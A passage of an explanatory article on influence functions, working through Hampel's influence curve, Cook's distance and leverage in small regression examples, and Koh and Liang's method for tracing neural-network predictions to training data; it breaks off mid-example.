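# Influence functions for inputs outside the training set: from Cook's distance and Koh and Liang to shared dependence on learned parameters

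## Influence and the mathematics it needs

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one sample counted for slightly more in the fitting. The model can be anything from a straight line through a scatter of points to a language model with billions of parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. Every sample affects the same parameters, and the model uses those parameters to answer every later input, so each answer depends to some degree on a great many samples. Influence functions estimate which other samples the answer to a given input depends on through these shared parameters.

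Influence functions began in robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can change an estimate. Cook's distance is a related measure in that field. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to neural networks to trace a prediction back to training samples. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) have since applied versions of them to inputs that the model never trained on.

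### Provenance and shared dependence

People who ask what an answer depends on often want to know which training sample caused it. If a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, for example, its training data may include documents with that date, and an engineer who finds them knows what to delete. Researchers call this kind of search "training data attribution", and it is what Koh and Liang had in mind.

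Shared dependence is a property of the finished model. Two prompts from outside the training data share dependence if they rely on the same parameters, so that a small change to the weights that spoils the answer to one would also spoil the answer to the other. Neither prompt was used in training, so neither caused the model to be the way it is. Adam and colleagues call this relation functional coupling, meaning the degree to which the losses on two inputs respond alike to the same parameter changes, and they explicitly distinguish it from provenance. Keenan and colleagues also move away from provenance, but for a practical purpose. They replace "which training sample caused this behavior?" with "can any trusted sample explain this behavior?", where a trusted sample is one on which the model is believed to work by its normal mechanisms.

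The two questions can have quite different answers for the same input, and expressing either answer as a number leaves out the reason for it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that a training sample can score high for a query because they share some feature other than the one the investigator cares about.

### A model with two parameters

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a model predicts the price of a café order as $a$ times the number of coffees plus $b$ times the number of cakes. The parameters $a$ and $b$ are the prices of one coffee and one cake, which the model learns from old receipts. Its training set, the samples that determine the fit, holds 100 receipts, 96 for a single coffee and 4 for a single cake. Receipts for the same item differ slightly because staff give discounts and mistype.

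A loss measures how badly the model does on one sample. Here it is half the square of the difference in cents between the predicted price and the price on the receipt. The training loss is the sum of the losses over all 100 receipts, and fitting the model means finding the $a$ and $b$ that make this sum smallest. The best $a$ is the average price on the coffee receipts, and the best $b$ is the average price on the cake receipts.

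The training loss, plotted as height over $a$ and $b$, forms a bowl with the fitted parameters at the bottom. The bowl is steeper along $a$ than along $b$. Moving $a$ one cent from its best value affects 96 receipts and adds 48 to the training loss, while moving $b$ one cent affects 4 receipts and adds 2.

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. At the bottom of the bowl the gradient of the training loss is zero, because the pulls of the 100 receipts cancel. The gradient of a single receipt's loss usually isn't. A cake receipt that stands 48 cents above the fitted price has the gradient $(0, -48)$: raising $b$ would reduce the loss on this receipt, at a rate of 48 per cent of price, and changing $a$ would do nothing to it. So a sample's gradient shows which parameters its loss depends on at the moment, and how strongly. Computing it requires the sample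 and the fitted model and nothing else, which means that a receipt printed this morning has a gradient just as an old one does. (There is a catch. If the model predicts a receipt exactly, the gradient of this loss is zero, even though the prediction plainly uses the same prices.)

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move, which is to say the curvature of the bowl. For the café,

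$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 96 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries are zero because no training receipt includes both coffee and cake. If some did, those entries would be positive, and the bowl would be steepest in a direction that combines $a$ and $b$.

An observable is the number whose response we want to know. It could be the price $b$ or the predicted cost of a coffee and two cakes. For neural networks, it is most often the loss on a chosen input.

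### Sharp and flat directions

A direction in parameter space is sharp if the training loss curves strongly along it, and flat if the loss hardly curves. Every Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. In the café example, the sharp direction is the price of coffee, with eigenvalue 96, and the flatter direction is the price of cake, with eigenvalue 4.

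Curvature determines how far the parameters move under a given push. When one receipt gets extra weight, its gradient pushes the parameters up from the bottom of the bowl until the slope pushes back equally hard. In a bowl of curvature $c$, the slope at distance $d$ from the bottom is $c \times d$, so a push of size $g$ moves the parameters a distance of $g/c$. A push of 48 therefore moves the price of coffee, $a$, by 48/96, or half a cent, and the price of cake, $b$, by 48/4, or 12 cents. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Ninety-five other coffee receipts hold $a$ in place, while only three other cake receipts hold $b$.

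Trained networks are far more lopsided than the café. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the exact curvature of a classifier of handwritten digits with 386 parameters. Most of the eigenvalues lie near zero or slightly below it, and only a few directions have substantial positive curvature. In a recurrent network with 4,611 parameters, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) puts the effective number of curved directions at about 23. For GPT-2 Medium, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) reports that 34 directions account for 94.5% of the spectrum's energy.

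In the recurrent network, the eigenvalues decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the size of the "flat" part depends on where one draws the line. This limits any argument that places one kind of behaviour in sharp directions and another in flat ones. Keenan and colleagues make such an argument, and they concede that no single threshold separates the two cleanly.

The loss is perfectly flat in some directions. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by a positive number, and dividing the weights leading out by the same number, doesn't change what the network computes, so the loss stays constant whatever the data. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that symmetries of a network force many eigenvalues to be exactly zero under fairly general conditions.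 Similarly, if the café had never sold a cake, every value of $b$ would fit the receipts equally well, and computing the distance $g/c$ would require dividing by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, note that this amounts to adding a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards their trained values.

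Negative eigenvalues are a different problem, because the loss curves downward along those directions and the trained parameters are therefore not at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. The estimate is rough, because it comes from ten iterations of an approximate algorithm on one small text collection, without knowledge of the model's own training data. Still, it is consistent with the common practice of stopping the training of large models well before the loss reaches a minimum.

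### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to find a sample's effect on a model is to remove it, refit the model and measure the difference. In the café example, this takes seconds. Removing the cake receipt that is 48 cents above the cake average leaves three receipts, whose average is 16 cents lower. Removing a coffee receipt that is 48 cents above the coffee average lowers the estimated price of coffee by 48/95 of a cent, just over half a cent.

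Leave-one-out retraining requires no assumptions about the loss's convexity or curvature, so it is the standard that faster methods try to match. But it requires a separate training run for each sample, which Koh and Liang called "prohibitively slow" in 2017. Nine years later, Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as infeasible at the scale of large language models.

One retraining run per sample is not enough, because training is partly random. Networks start from random weights and see their data in random order, so training twice on identical data can give two different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A single comparison between models trained with and without a sample therefore mixes the effect of removing the sample with the effect of this randomness. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise. In *LoRIF* (2026),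 a test of 50 removed examples on the small version of GPT-2 used 50 random seeds, with one full model and 50 reduced models for each seed, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on many random subsets of their data and compared the variance due to the random seed with the variance due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the seed contributed 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. The ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. These ratios understate the relative noise in leave-one-out retraining, because two random subsets differ in many samples and removing a single sample should have a much smaller effect.

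### The influence function

An influence function replaces retraining with a derivative. Instead of deleting a sample, we change its weight in the training loss by a very small amount. This slightly shifts the parameters that minimize the loss, which in turn slightly changes the observable. The sample's influence on the observable is the rate at which the observable changes with the sample's weight.

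In words, it is minus the gradient of the observable, times the inverse of the Hessian, times the gradient of the sample's loss. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, \phi) = -\,\nabla \phi(w^*)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(z; w^*),$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters, $z$ for the sample, $\ell(z; w)$ for its loss, $\phi$ for the observable and $H$ for the Hessian of the training loss at $w^*$.

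The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sample's gradient describes how the sample acts on the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a parameter change by dividing its component along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. The gradient of the observable converts the parameter change into a change in the observable. The minus sign is there because fitting moves the parameters against the gradient to reduce the loss.

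For the cake receipt that stands 48 cents too high, with the price $b$ as the observable, the formula gives $-1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-48) = 12$. Extra weight on this receipt raises the price of cake by 12 cents per unit of weight. Deleting the receipt removes one unit, so the estimated fall is 12 cents, while the true fall is 16. For the equally high coffee receipt, the estimated fall is 0.5 cents and the true fall is 0.505. The cake estimate is less accurate because the formula uses the curvature with all the receipts in place, and deleting one of four cake receipts changes that curvature much more than deleting one of 96 coffee receipts does.

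Signs and scales differ between papers. With the formula above, a negative influence on a loss means that giving the sample more weight would reduce that loss, so helpful samples have negative scores. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign, which makes those scores positive. Koh and Liang define the Hessian from the average loss over $n$ training samples, while the café example uses the sum. With the average, removing a sample corresponds to a weight change of $-1/n$.

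A harder problem is that the derivation assumes the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, identify the failure of these assumptions as the main conceptual problem with applying the formula to modern networks. Flat directions in the loss mean that there is no single minimum, and early stopping ends training before it reaches one. Damping still allows a score to be computed, but the derivation no longer guarantees that the score predicts what retraining would do.

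The formula does not require $z$ to come from the training set. Grosse and colleagues state it for the addition of a new example, whose weight starts at zero, and they observe that adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects to first order. The observable can be the loss on another new input. Suppose two new cake receipts are 10 and 20 cents above the fitted price. Their score is $-(-10) \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-20) = -50$, so fitting either one a little more closely would lower the loss on the other. A new coffee receipt and a new cake receipt have a score of zero, since their gradients have no parameter in common.

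An order for one coffee and one cake shares one parameter with the coffee order and the other with the cake order. If its receipt is also 20 cents above the prediction, its score is again $-50$ with the cake receipt that is 10 cents too high, but only about $-2$ with a coffee receipt that is 10 cents too high. The gradients overlap by the same amount in both cases, but the curvature differs, so a parameter that the training data determines loosely counts 24 times as much as one it determines firmly. Swapping the two receipts leaves all these scores unchanged because the Hessian is symmetric.

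## Cook's distance and the influence function in regression

The original definition of influence already covered observations (single samples, such as one café receipt) outside the dataset. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as the derivative of an estimator, which exists for any value an observation could take, recorded or not. Three years later, R. Dennis Cook asked the narrower question of how far a regression moves if we delete one of the observations it was fitted to. The two questions have the same answer to first order, but their exact answers differ, and in linear regression both are short enough to work out by hand.

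### Hampel's influence curve

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as the mean or the median. Hampel treated it as a function $T$ of a whole probability distribution $F$. Suppose we now mix in a little probability at a point $x$, so that a draw comes from $F$ with probability $1-t$ and equals $x$ with probability $t$. The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate changes as $t$ grows from zero:

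$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t},$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution that always gives $x$. Plotted against $x$ it makes a curve, hence the name, though "influence function" later became more common. The curve is defined even where $x$ is very unlikely under $F$.

The mean of the mixture is $(1-t)\mu + tx$, where $\mu$ is the old mean, so its influence curve is the straight line $x - \mu$, which has no upper limit. For the median $m$ of a smooth distribution, extra probability above $m$ moves the median up by about $t/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density at the median, until half the probability lies below it again. The influence is therefore $1/(2f(m))$ for every $x$ above the median and $-1/(2f(m))$ for every $x$ below. For a standard normal distribution, the influence is about 1.25 for every positive $x$, however large.

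The numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4 have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. Adding a sixth number, 100, raises the mean to 17 and the median to 0.5. If the sixth number is 10,000 instead, the mean rises to 1,667 but the median is still 0.5. Statisticians working on robust methods look for estimators like the median, whose influence curve is bounded.

However, the curve describes only the effect of small weights. In this list of five, the median stays at 0 until the new number carries a sixth of the total weight, so its derivative at zero weight is zero, but adding the number outright does move the median. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, has no such jumps, but its derivative can still differ greatly from the full change.

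### A line through five points

The same five numbers can be treated as heights $y = -2, -1, 0, 1, 4$ at evenly spaced positions $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$. The first four points lie on the line $y = x$, and the last is two units above it. Least squares finds the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances, giving the line $y = 0.4 + 1.4x$. At $x = 2$ the line's height is 3.2, so the last point has a residual (observed minus fitted value) of 0.8.

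With half the squared residual as the loss, as in the café example, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 5 is the number of observations and the 10 is the sum of the squared $x$ values. The other entries are zero because the $x$ values sum to zero. If we write an observation's position as $u = (1, x)$ and its residual as $e$, the gradient of its loss is $-e\,u$, and its influence on the two parameters is

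$$e\,H^{-1}u = \left(\frac{e}{5},\; \frac{e\,x}{10}\right).$$

For the last point, both components are 0.16, so the first-order estimate is that deleting it lowers the intercept and the slope by 0.16 each.

An observation at any point $(x, y)$ has an influence of $x\,(y - 0.4 - 1.4x)/10$ on the slope. The influence is zero on the fitted line, where the gradient vanishes, and at $x = 0$, where the observation changes only the intercept, however far $y$ is from the line. At any other $x$, the influence grows without limit as $y$ moves away from the line, and for a given residual it grows with the distance of $x$ from the centre. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may therefore reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables.

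### The exact effect of deleting or adding an observation

Deleting the last point leaves four points on the line $y = x$. The slope falls from 1.4 to 1, a drop of 0.4 rather than 0.16.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose we change an observation's weight by $\varepsilon$ and refit. Deletion is $\varepsilon = -1$, and adding a new observation at full weight is $\varepsilon = 1$. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the parameters, and let $r$ be the observation's residual after the refit. The old training loss is an exact quadratic bowl, so its slope at the new parameters is $H\Delta$. At the new minimum this slope must balance the push from the changed weight, which is $\varepsilon\, r\, u$. Hence

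$$\Delta = \varepsilon\, r\, H^{-1}u.$$

This is the first-order estimate, except that it has the residual after the refit in place of the residual before it. The two residuals are easy to relate. The refit moves the fitted value at the observation's own position by $u^{\top}\Delta = \varepsilon\, r\, h$, where

$$h = u^{\top}H^{-1}u = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{x^2}{10}.$$

So $r = e - \varepsilon\, r\, h$, which gives $r = e/(1 + \varepsilon h)$, and therefore

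$$\Delta = \frac{\varepsilon\, e}{1 + \varepsilon h}\,H^{-1}u.$$

The quantity $h$ is the observation's leverage, which measures how strongly its position lets it pull the fit. It doesn't depend on the label $y$. The last point has a leverage of 0.6, so raising its $y$ by one unit and refitting would raise the line at $x = 2$ by 0.6. Within a dataset, leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of parameters, which is 2 for a straight line.

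With $\varepsilon = -1$ the denominator is $1 - h$. For the last point this is 0.4, and dividing the first-order estimate of 0.16 by it gives 0.4, the same drop as refitting. The first-order estimate is too small because it leaves out the growth in the point's residual, from 0.8 to 2, when the line is refitted without it. The same rule applies to the café receipts, where one of four cake receipts has a leverage of 1/4, and dividing the estimated 12 cents by 3/4 gives the true 16.

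| Observation | Residual | Leverage | Slope change on deletion, first order | Slope change on deletion, exact | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.08 | +0.20 | 0.56 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.3 | +0.08 | +0.11 | 0.37 |
| (2, 4) | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.40 | 2.25 |

The first-order estimates are too small, and by different factors for different points. They are equal for $(-2, -2)$ and $(1, 1)$, but the true effect of deleting $(-2, -2)$ is nearly twice that of deleting $(1, 1)$.

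Next we add a new observation at $x = 4$, $y = 4$ to the original five. The line predicts 6 there, so the residual is −2, and the influence on the slope is $-2 \times 4/10 = -0.8$. The exact change in the slope is much smaller, $-0.8/2.8$ or about −0.29, because the new position has $h = 1/5 + 16/10 = 1.8$ and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the denominator is $1 + h = 2.8$. ($h$ can exceed 1 for a position outside the dataset.)

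The first-order estimate is impossible here. It would lower the line at $x = 4$ from 6 to 2.4, well past the observed value of 4 that is pulling it down. In the actual refit, the residual shrinks as the line approaches the observation, so the line stops at about 4.71.

In least squares the first-order formula, which differs only in sign between the two cases, therefore always underestimates the effect of a deletion and overestimates the effect of an addition. Both errors are small when leverage is small. The average leverage in a regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ observations is $p/n$, so the errors are usually small in a model with ten parameters and 10,000 observations. If there are as many parameters as observations and the fit passes through every point, all the leverages are 1 and the deletion formula divides by zero. This is one reason to be careful about applying these results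 to neural networks.

Some statistical methods deliberately use the derivative in place of deletion. The jackknife estimates the standard error of an estimate by leaving out each observation in turn and measuring how much the results vary. Louis Jaeckel's *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, replaced each deletion with an infinitesimal change in that observation's weight. Hampel's paper also relates the influence curve to the jackknife. For the slope of the five-point line, the ordinary jackknife gives a standard error of 0.41 and the infinitesimal version gives 0.20. The gap is large because the leverages in such a small dataset are high.

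### Cook's distance

Deleting an observation changes every parameter estimate, and the analyst needs a way to judge whether the changes are large. A slope change of 0.4 may be trivial in one regression and serious in another. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed measuring the change relative to the uncertainty already in the estimates.

If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the parameters when we delete observation $i$, Cook's distance is

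$$D_i = \frac{\Delta_i^{\top} H \Delta_i}{p\,s^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared changes in the fitted values. It is also the amount by which the sum of squared residuals on the full dataset rises when the parameters move by $\Delta_i$. The denominator is the number of parameters $p$ times $s^2$, the estimated variance of the noise, which is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n - p$. Dividing by $s^2$ removes the units, so Cook's distance is the same whether $y$ is in dollars or cents.

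Deleting the last of the five points moves the fitted values by 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, ignoring signs. Their squares add up to 2.4. The squared residuals of the full fit add up to 1.6, so $s^2 = 1.6/3$, or 0.533, and Cook's distance is $2.4/(2 \times 0.533) = 2.25$.

Computed this way, the measure would seem to need a separate regression for every observation. The deletion formula avoids that, because everything in it comes from the full fit:

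$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad t_i^2 = \frac{e_i^2}{s^2(1-h_i)}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the studentized residual, which is the residual divided by its own standard error. This division matters because an observation with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, and so tends to have a small residual even when its $y$ is badly wrong. The last point has $t^2 = 3$ and $h/(1-h) = 1.5$, so its Cook's distance is half of $3 \times 1.5$, which is again 2.25. The point $(1, 1)$ has a raw residual of the same size, but its Cook's distance is only 0.37 because it lies closer to the centre.

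Cook's distance is the product of a residual term and a leverage term, so very different observations can have the same value. In Cook's example, four hypothetical observations have studentized residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, and all have the same Cook's distance. An analyst could reject the last two as outliers in $y$, but the first two fit the model reasonably well and are influential because of their predictor values. Cook therefore recommended that regression programs print both components alongside the distance.

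Checking residuals and leverage separately can miss the most influential observation, though. Cook reanalysed a well-known dataset that relates US employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 has the largest studentized residual and 1962 has the highest leverage, but 1951 has the largest Cook's distance because it is fairly high on both. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

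### Cut-offs and their weaknesses

Cook used confidence regions to judge whether a distance is large. A 50% confidence region for a regression is an ellipse around the estimated parameters (an ellipsoid if there are more than two) whose size depends on the noise in the data. At its edge, the formula for Cook's distance equals the median of the F distribution with $p$ and $n - p$ degrees of freedom. If an observation's distance equals that median, deleting it moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% region. Cook thought this might be cause for concern, and suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis the estimate should stay well within roughly the 10% region when any one observation is deleted.

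For the five points, the 50% edge is at 0.88 and the 10% edge is at 0.11. The last point has a Cook's distance of 2.25, near the edge of the 75% region. But $(-2, -2)$ and $(1, 1)$ are also beyond the 10% edge, although they lie exactly on the line that four of the five points share. Their residuals are sizeable only because the last point has tilted the fit away from them. A large Cook's distance means that removing the observation would move the fit, but it doesn't show which observation is at fault. The comparison isn't a significance test either. Cook's distance doesn't follow an F distribution, so the 50% that labels a region isn't a probability about the observation at its edge.

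Many analysts use a fixed cut-off of 1 instead, a rule of thumb usually traced to Cook and Weisberg (1982), *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. In large datasets it flags almost nothing. An observation of average leverage has a Cook's distance of $t^2/(n-p)$, where $t$ is its studentized residual. Since $t^2$ can never exceed $n-p$, the distance cannot exceed 1 however wrong the observation's $y$ is. Another common cut-off, $4/n$, flags too many observations. In a large dataset, it flags an observation of average leverage if its studentized residual is greater than about 2 in absolute value, which happens about one time in twenty with normally distributed noise. An analyst with 10,000 good observations would have about 500 to inspect. Ranking the observations and looking for ones that stand apart seems more useful than relying on either cut-off.

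Ranking doesn't help with masking, where influential observations hide one another. Suppose the dataset contains a second observation at $(2, 4)$. The fit becomes $0.5 + 1.5x$. Deleting either copy lowers the slope only to 1.4, because the other copy remains, while deleting both lowers it to 1. The Cook's distance of each copy is 0.24, down from 2.25 for the single point. The largest distance, 0.80, now belongs to $(-2, -2)$, and the $4/n$ rule would flag that point but neither copy. Deleting observations in groups would expose the pair, but the number of groups grows very quickly, and Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, described group deletion as neither easy to carry out nor well understood.

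### Deletion and small changes in weight

In his 1986 paper, Cook also questioned whether deletion is always the right change to study. Deletion makes sense if an observation might be a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, but an analyst may have a milder worry, for example that some observations are noisier than the model assumes. Cook considered a case in which the true variance of an observation could be anywhere from half to twice the assumed value, a discrepancy that often goes undetected in practice. To study this case, the analyst would vary the observation's weight between 2 and 0.5.

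The exact formula also applies to these intermediate weights. Halving the weight of the last of the five points ($\varepsilon = -0.5$) lowers the slope by $0.08/0.7$, or 0.11, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 0.29. The second drop is larger because the observation keeps most of its effect on the fitted line until its weight is close to zero.

Cook illustrated this with two observations that have equal Cook's distances but leverages of 0.95 and 0.01. Halving the weight of the first causes about 0.2% of the squared movement in the fitted values that deleting it would cause. For the second, the figure is about 25%. Near full weight, the fit is almost 400 times as sensitive to the weight of the low-leverage observation, measured by the curvature of this squared movement.

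An influence function measures this second kind of sensitivity. Substituting the first-order parameter changes into the formula for Cook's distance gives $(1-h)^2 D$, which can rank the observations differently. Among the five points, $(-2, -2)$ has a larger Cook's distance than $(1, 1)$, at 0.56 against 0.37, but a smaller first-order value, at 0.09 against 0.18. Both rankings are valid because Cook's distance measures the effect of removing an observation, while the first-order version measures sensitivity to reweighting it slightly.

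Cook was nonetheless sceptical of using Hampel's curve to justify these diagnostics, and wrote that it "may be more of a hindrance than a help". The analyst has to construct the curve, choose one of its several finite-sample versions, and then choose how to reduce a vector of parameter changes to one number. The first-order and deletion formulas are two of those versions, and the reversal above shows that the choice between them matters. This is a fair objection to treating any one score as *the* influence of an observation, but a weaker objection to the derivative itself, which is well defined once we specify which weight is changing and what we are measuring.

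### The effect on a single prediction

Cook's distance adds up the changes in all the fitted values, but someone using a regression may care about only one prediction. The 1977 paper covers this case as well, and the position of the prediction, $v = (1, x')$, need not occur in the dataset. Deleting observation $i$ changes the prediction there by

$$-\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}\; v^{\top}H^{-1}u_i.$$

The first factor depends on how badly the line fits the observation. The second depends only on the two positions and the curvature, and for the five points it is $1/5 + x x'/10$. With the last point as the deleted observation, it equals 1 at $x' = 4$ and 0 at $x' = -1$. Deleting the point therefore lowers the prediction at 4 from 6 to 4, and leaves the prediction at −1 exactly where it was. (The old line and the new one cross there.)

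Cook squared the change and divided it by the estimated variance of the prediction. The result is $p D_i \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the fitted values at the two positions. It measures how closely they would vary together if we drew fresh noise for the same $x$ values and refitted many times. For the last point, $pD$ is 4.5, and the squared correlation is about 0.93 with the prediction at 4 and zero with the prediction at −1. Since a squared correlation cannot exceed 1, an observation with a negligible Cook's distance has a negligible effect on every prediction, measured on this scale. Computing the correlation requires no $y$ value at either position, so we can also do it when both positions are new, as in scores between pairs of unseen inputs.

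## Koh and Liang's method for tracing a prediction to training data

Cook's formula gives the exact effect of deleting an observation because the training loss of a linear regression is quadratic in the parameters. Most models have no such formula, since the curvature of their training loss changes as the parameters move. Koh and Liang therefore returned to the first-order estimate, which needs only the gradients and the curvature (the Hessian) at the trained parameters. Earlier statisticians had mostly worked with small datasets (an example in Cook and Weisberg's paper on the empirical influence function has 24 observations and 10 parameters), so they could invert the Hessian directly. Koh and Liang showed how to compute the influence scores without constructing the full Hessian.

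### From extra weight to a parameter change

Let $R(w)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training samples and $\bar H$ its Hessian, which is the Hessian of the summed loss divided by $n$. Koh and Liang assume that $R$ is strictly convex and that $\bar H$ has only positive eigenvalues, so $R$ has a single minimum $w^*$ and $\bar H$ is invertible.

Giving a sample $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ means that training now minimizes $R(w) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z; w)$. At the new minimum $w_\varepsilon$, the slope of this function is zero:

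$$\nabla R(w_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z; w_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This condition is exact, but we usually can't solve it for $w_\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, though, $w_\varepsilon$ is close to $w^*$. We can then replace each gradient with its value at $w^*$ plus its rate of change times the displacement $\Delta = w_\varepsilon - w^*$, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

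$$\big[\nabla R(w^*) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*)\big] + \big[\bar H + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z; w^*)\big]\Delta \approx 0.$$

The term $\nabla R(w^*)$ vanishes because $w^*$ minimizes $R$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \approx -\big[\bar H + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z; w^*)\big]^{-1}\,\varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

This is one step of Newton's method, which minimizes a function by fitting a quadratic bowl to it at the current point and jumping to the bottom of that bowl. Here the function is the reweighted training loss and the jump starts from the old parameters. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the sample's own curvature in the bracket stops mattering, and the rate of change is

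$$\frac{dw_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\bar H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

Dropping the sample's own curvature doesn't affect the derivative, but it causes an error when we use the derivative to predict a deletion. In linear regression, keeping that term reproduces the exact deletion formula, which divides by $1-h$, where $h$ is the leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins found in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) that dividing by $1-h$, with a suitably generalized leverage, also corrects most of the error in logistic regression models with about as many parameters as samples. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), they proved for a simple logistic model that the full Newton step is much more accurate than the influence function when the parameters far outnumber the deleted samples.

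### From the parameters to a test loss

The loss on a test input $z_{\text{test}}$ changes only because the parameters change. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the gradient of the test loss times the rate of change of the parameters:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}; w^*)^{\top}\,\bar H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

This is the general influence formula with the test loss as the observable, so helpful samples again have negative scores and harmful ones positive scores. Removing a sample corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{IF}(z, z_{\text{test}})$, which is positive for a helpful sample.

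In the café example, averaging makes the bowl 100 times flatter, so the cake receipt that is 48 cents too high has 100 times as much influence as before. Multiplying by $1/n$ cancels this increase, and the predicted fall in the price of cake is still 12 cents.

Choosing a test loss as the observable adds a second approximation. Suppose a new cake receipt is 10 cents above the fitted price. The formula predicts that removing the old receipt raises the loss on the new one by $10 \times 12 = 120$. But a price 12 cents lower leaves the new receipt 22 cents above it, and the loss goes from 50 to 242, a rise of 192. The chain rule treats the test loss as linear, so it misses the upward curvature. An observable that is linear in the parameters, such as the predicted price, doesn't have this problem.

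### Why similar-looking samples can be harmful

Koh and Liang used logistic regression to show what the formula adds to a search for similar inputs. A logistic regression with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, gives the correct label the probability $\sigma(y\,w^{\top}x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, and its gradient is $-\sigma(-y\,w^{\top}x)\,y\,x$. Putting two such gradients into the formula gives

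$$\mathrm{IF}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\,w^{\top}x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y\,w^{\top}x)\;x_{\text{test}}^{\top}\bar H^{-1}x.$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,w^{\top}x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training sample. It is 0.01 when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 99%, and 0.9 when it assigns the correct label 10%. Other things being equal, the second sample has 90 times as much influence as the first. Samples with high training loss are therefore more influential, and a few outliers can dominate the parameters.

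The inverse Hessian corrects for what the rest of the training data already determines. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and compared the full score with versions that omitted either the training-loss factor or the inverse Hessian. Omitting the training-loss factor gave large scores to many images with almost no influence. Omitting the inverse Hessian made every training image of a 7 appear helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 appear harmful.

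That last result holds because images are stored with non-negative pixel values. The inner product $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}x$ of two images therefore can't be negative, so the sign of the score depends only on whether their labels match. A nearest-neighbour search has the same limitation. Among images of equal overall brightness (equal sums of squared pixel values), the nearest neighbours are those with the largest inner products with the test image, and a neighbour with the same label always counts in favour of that label.

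An example with two pixels shows how a 7 can be harmful for another 7. Let the test image be $(3, 1)$, the training image $(1, 3)$, and the Hessian

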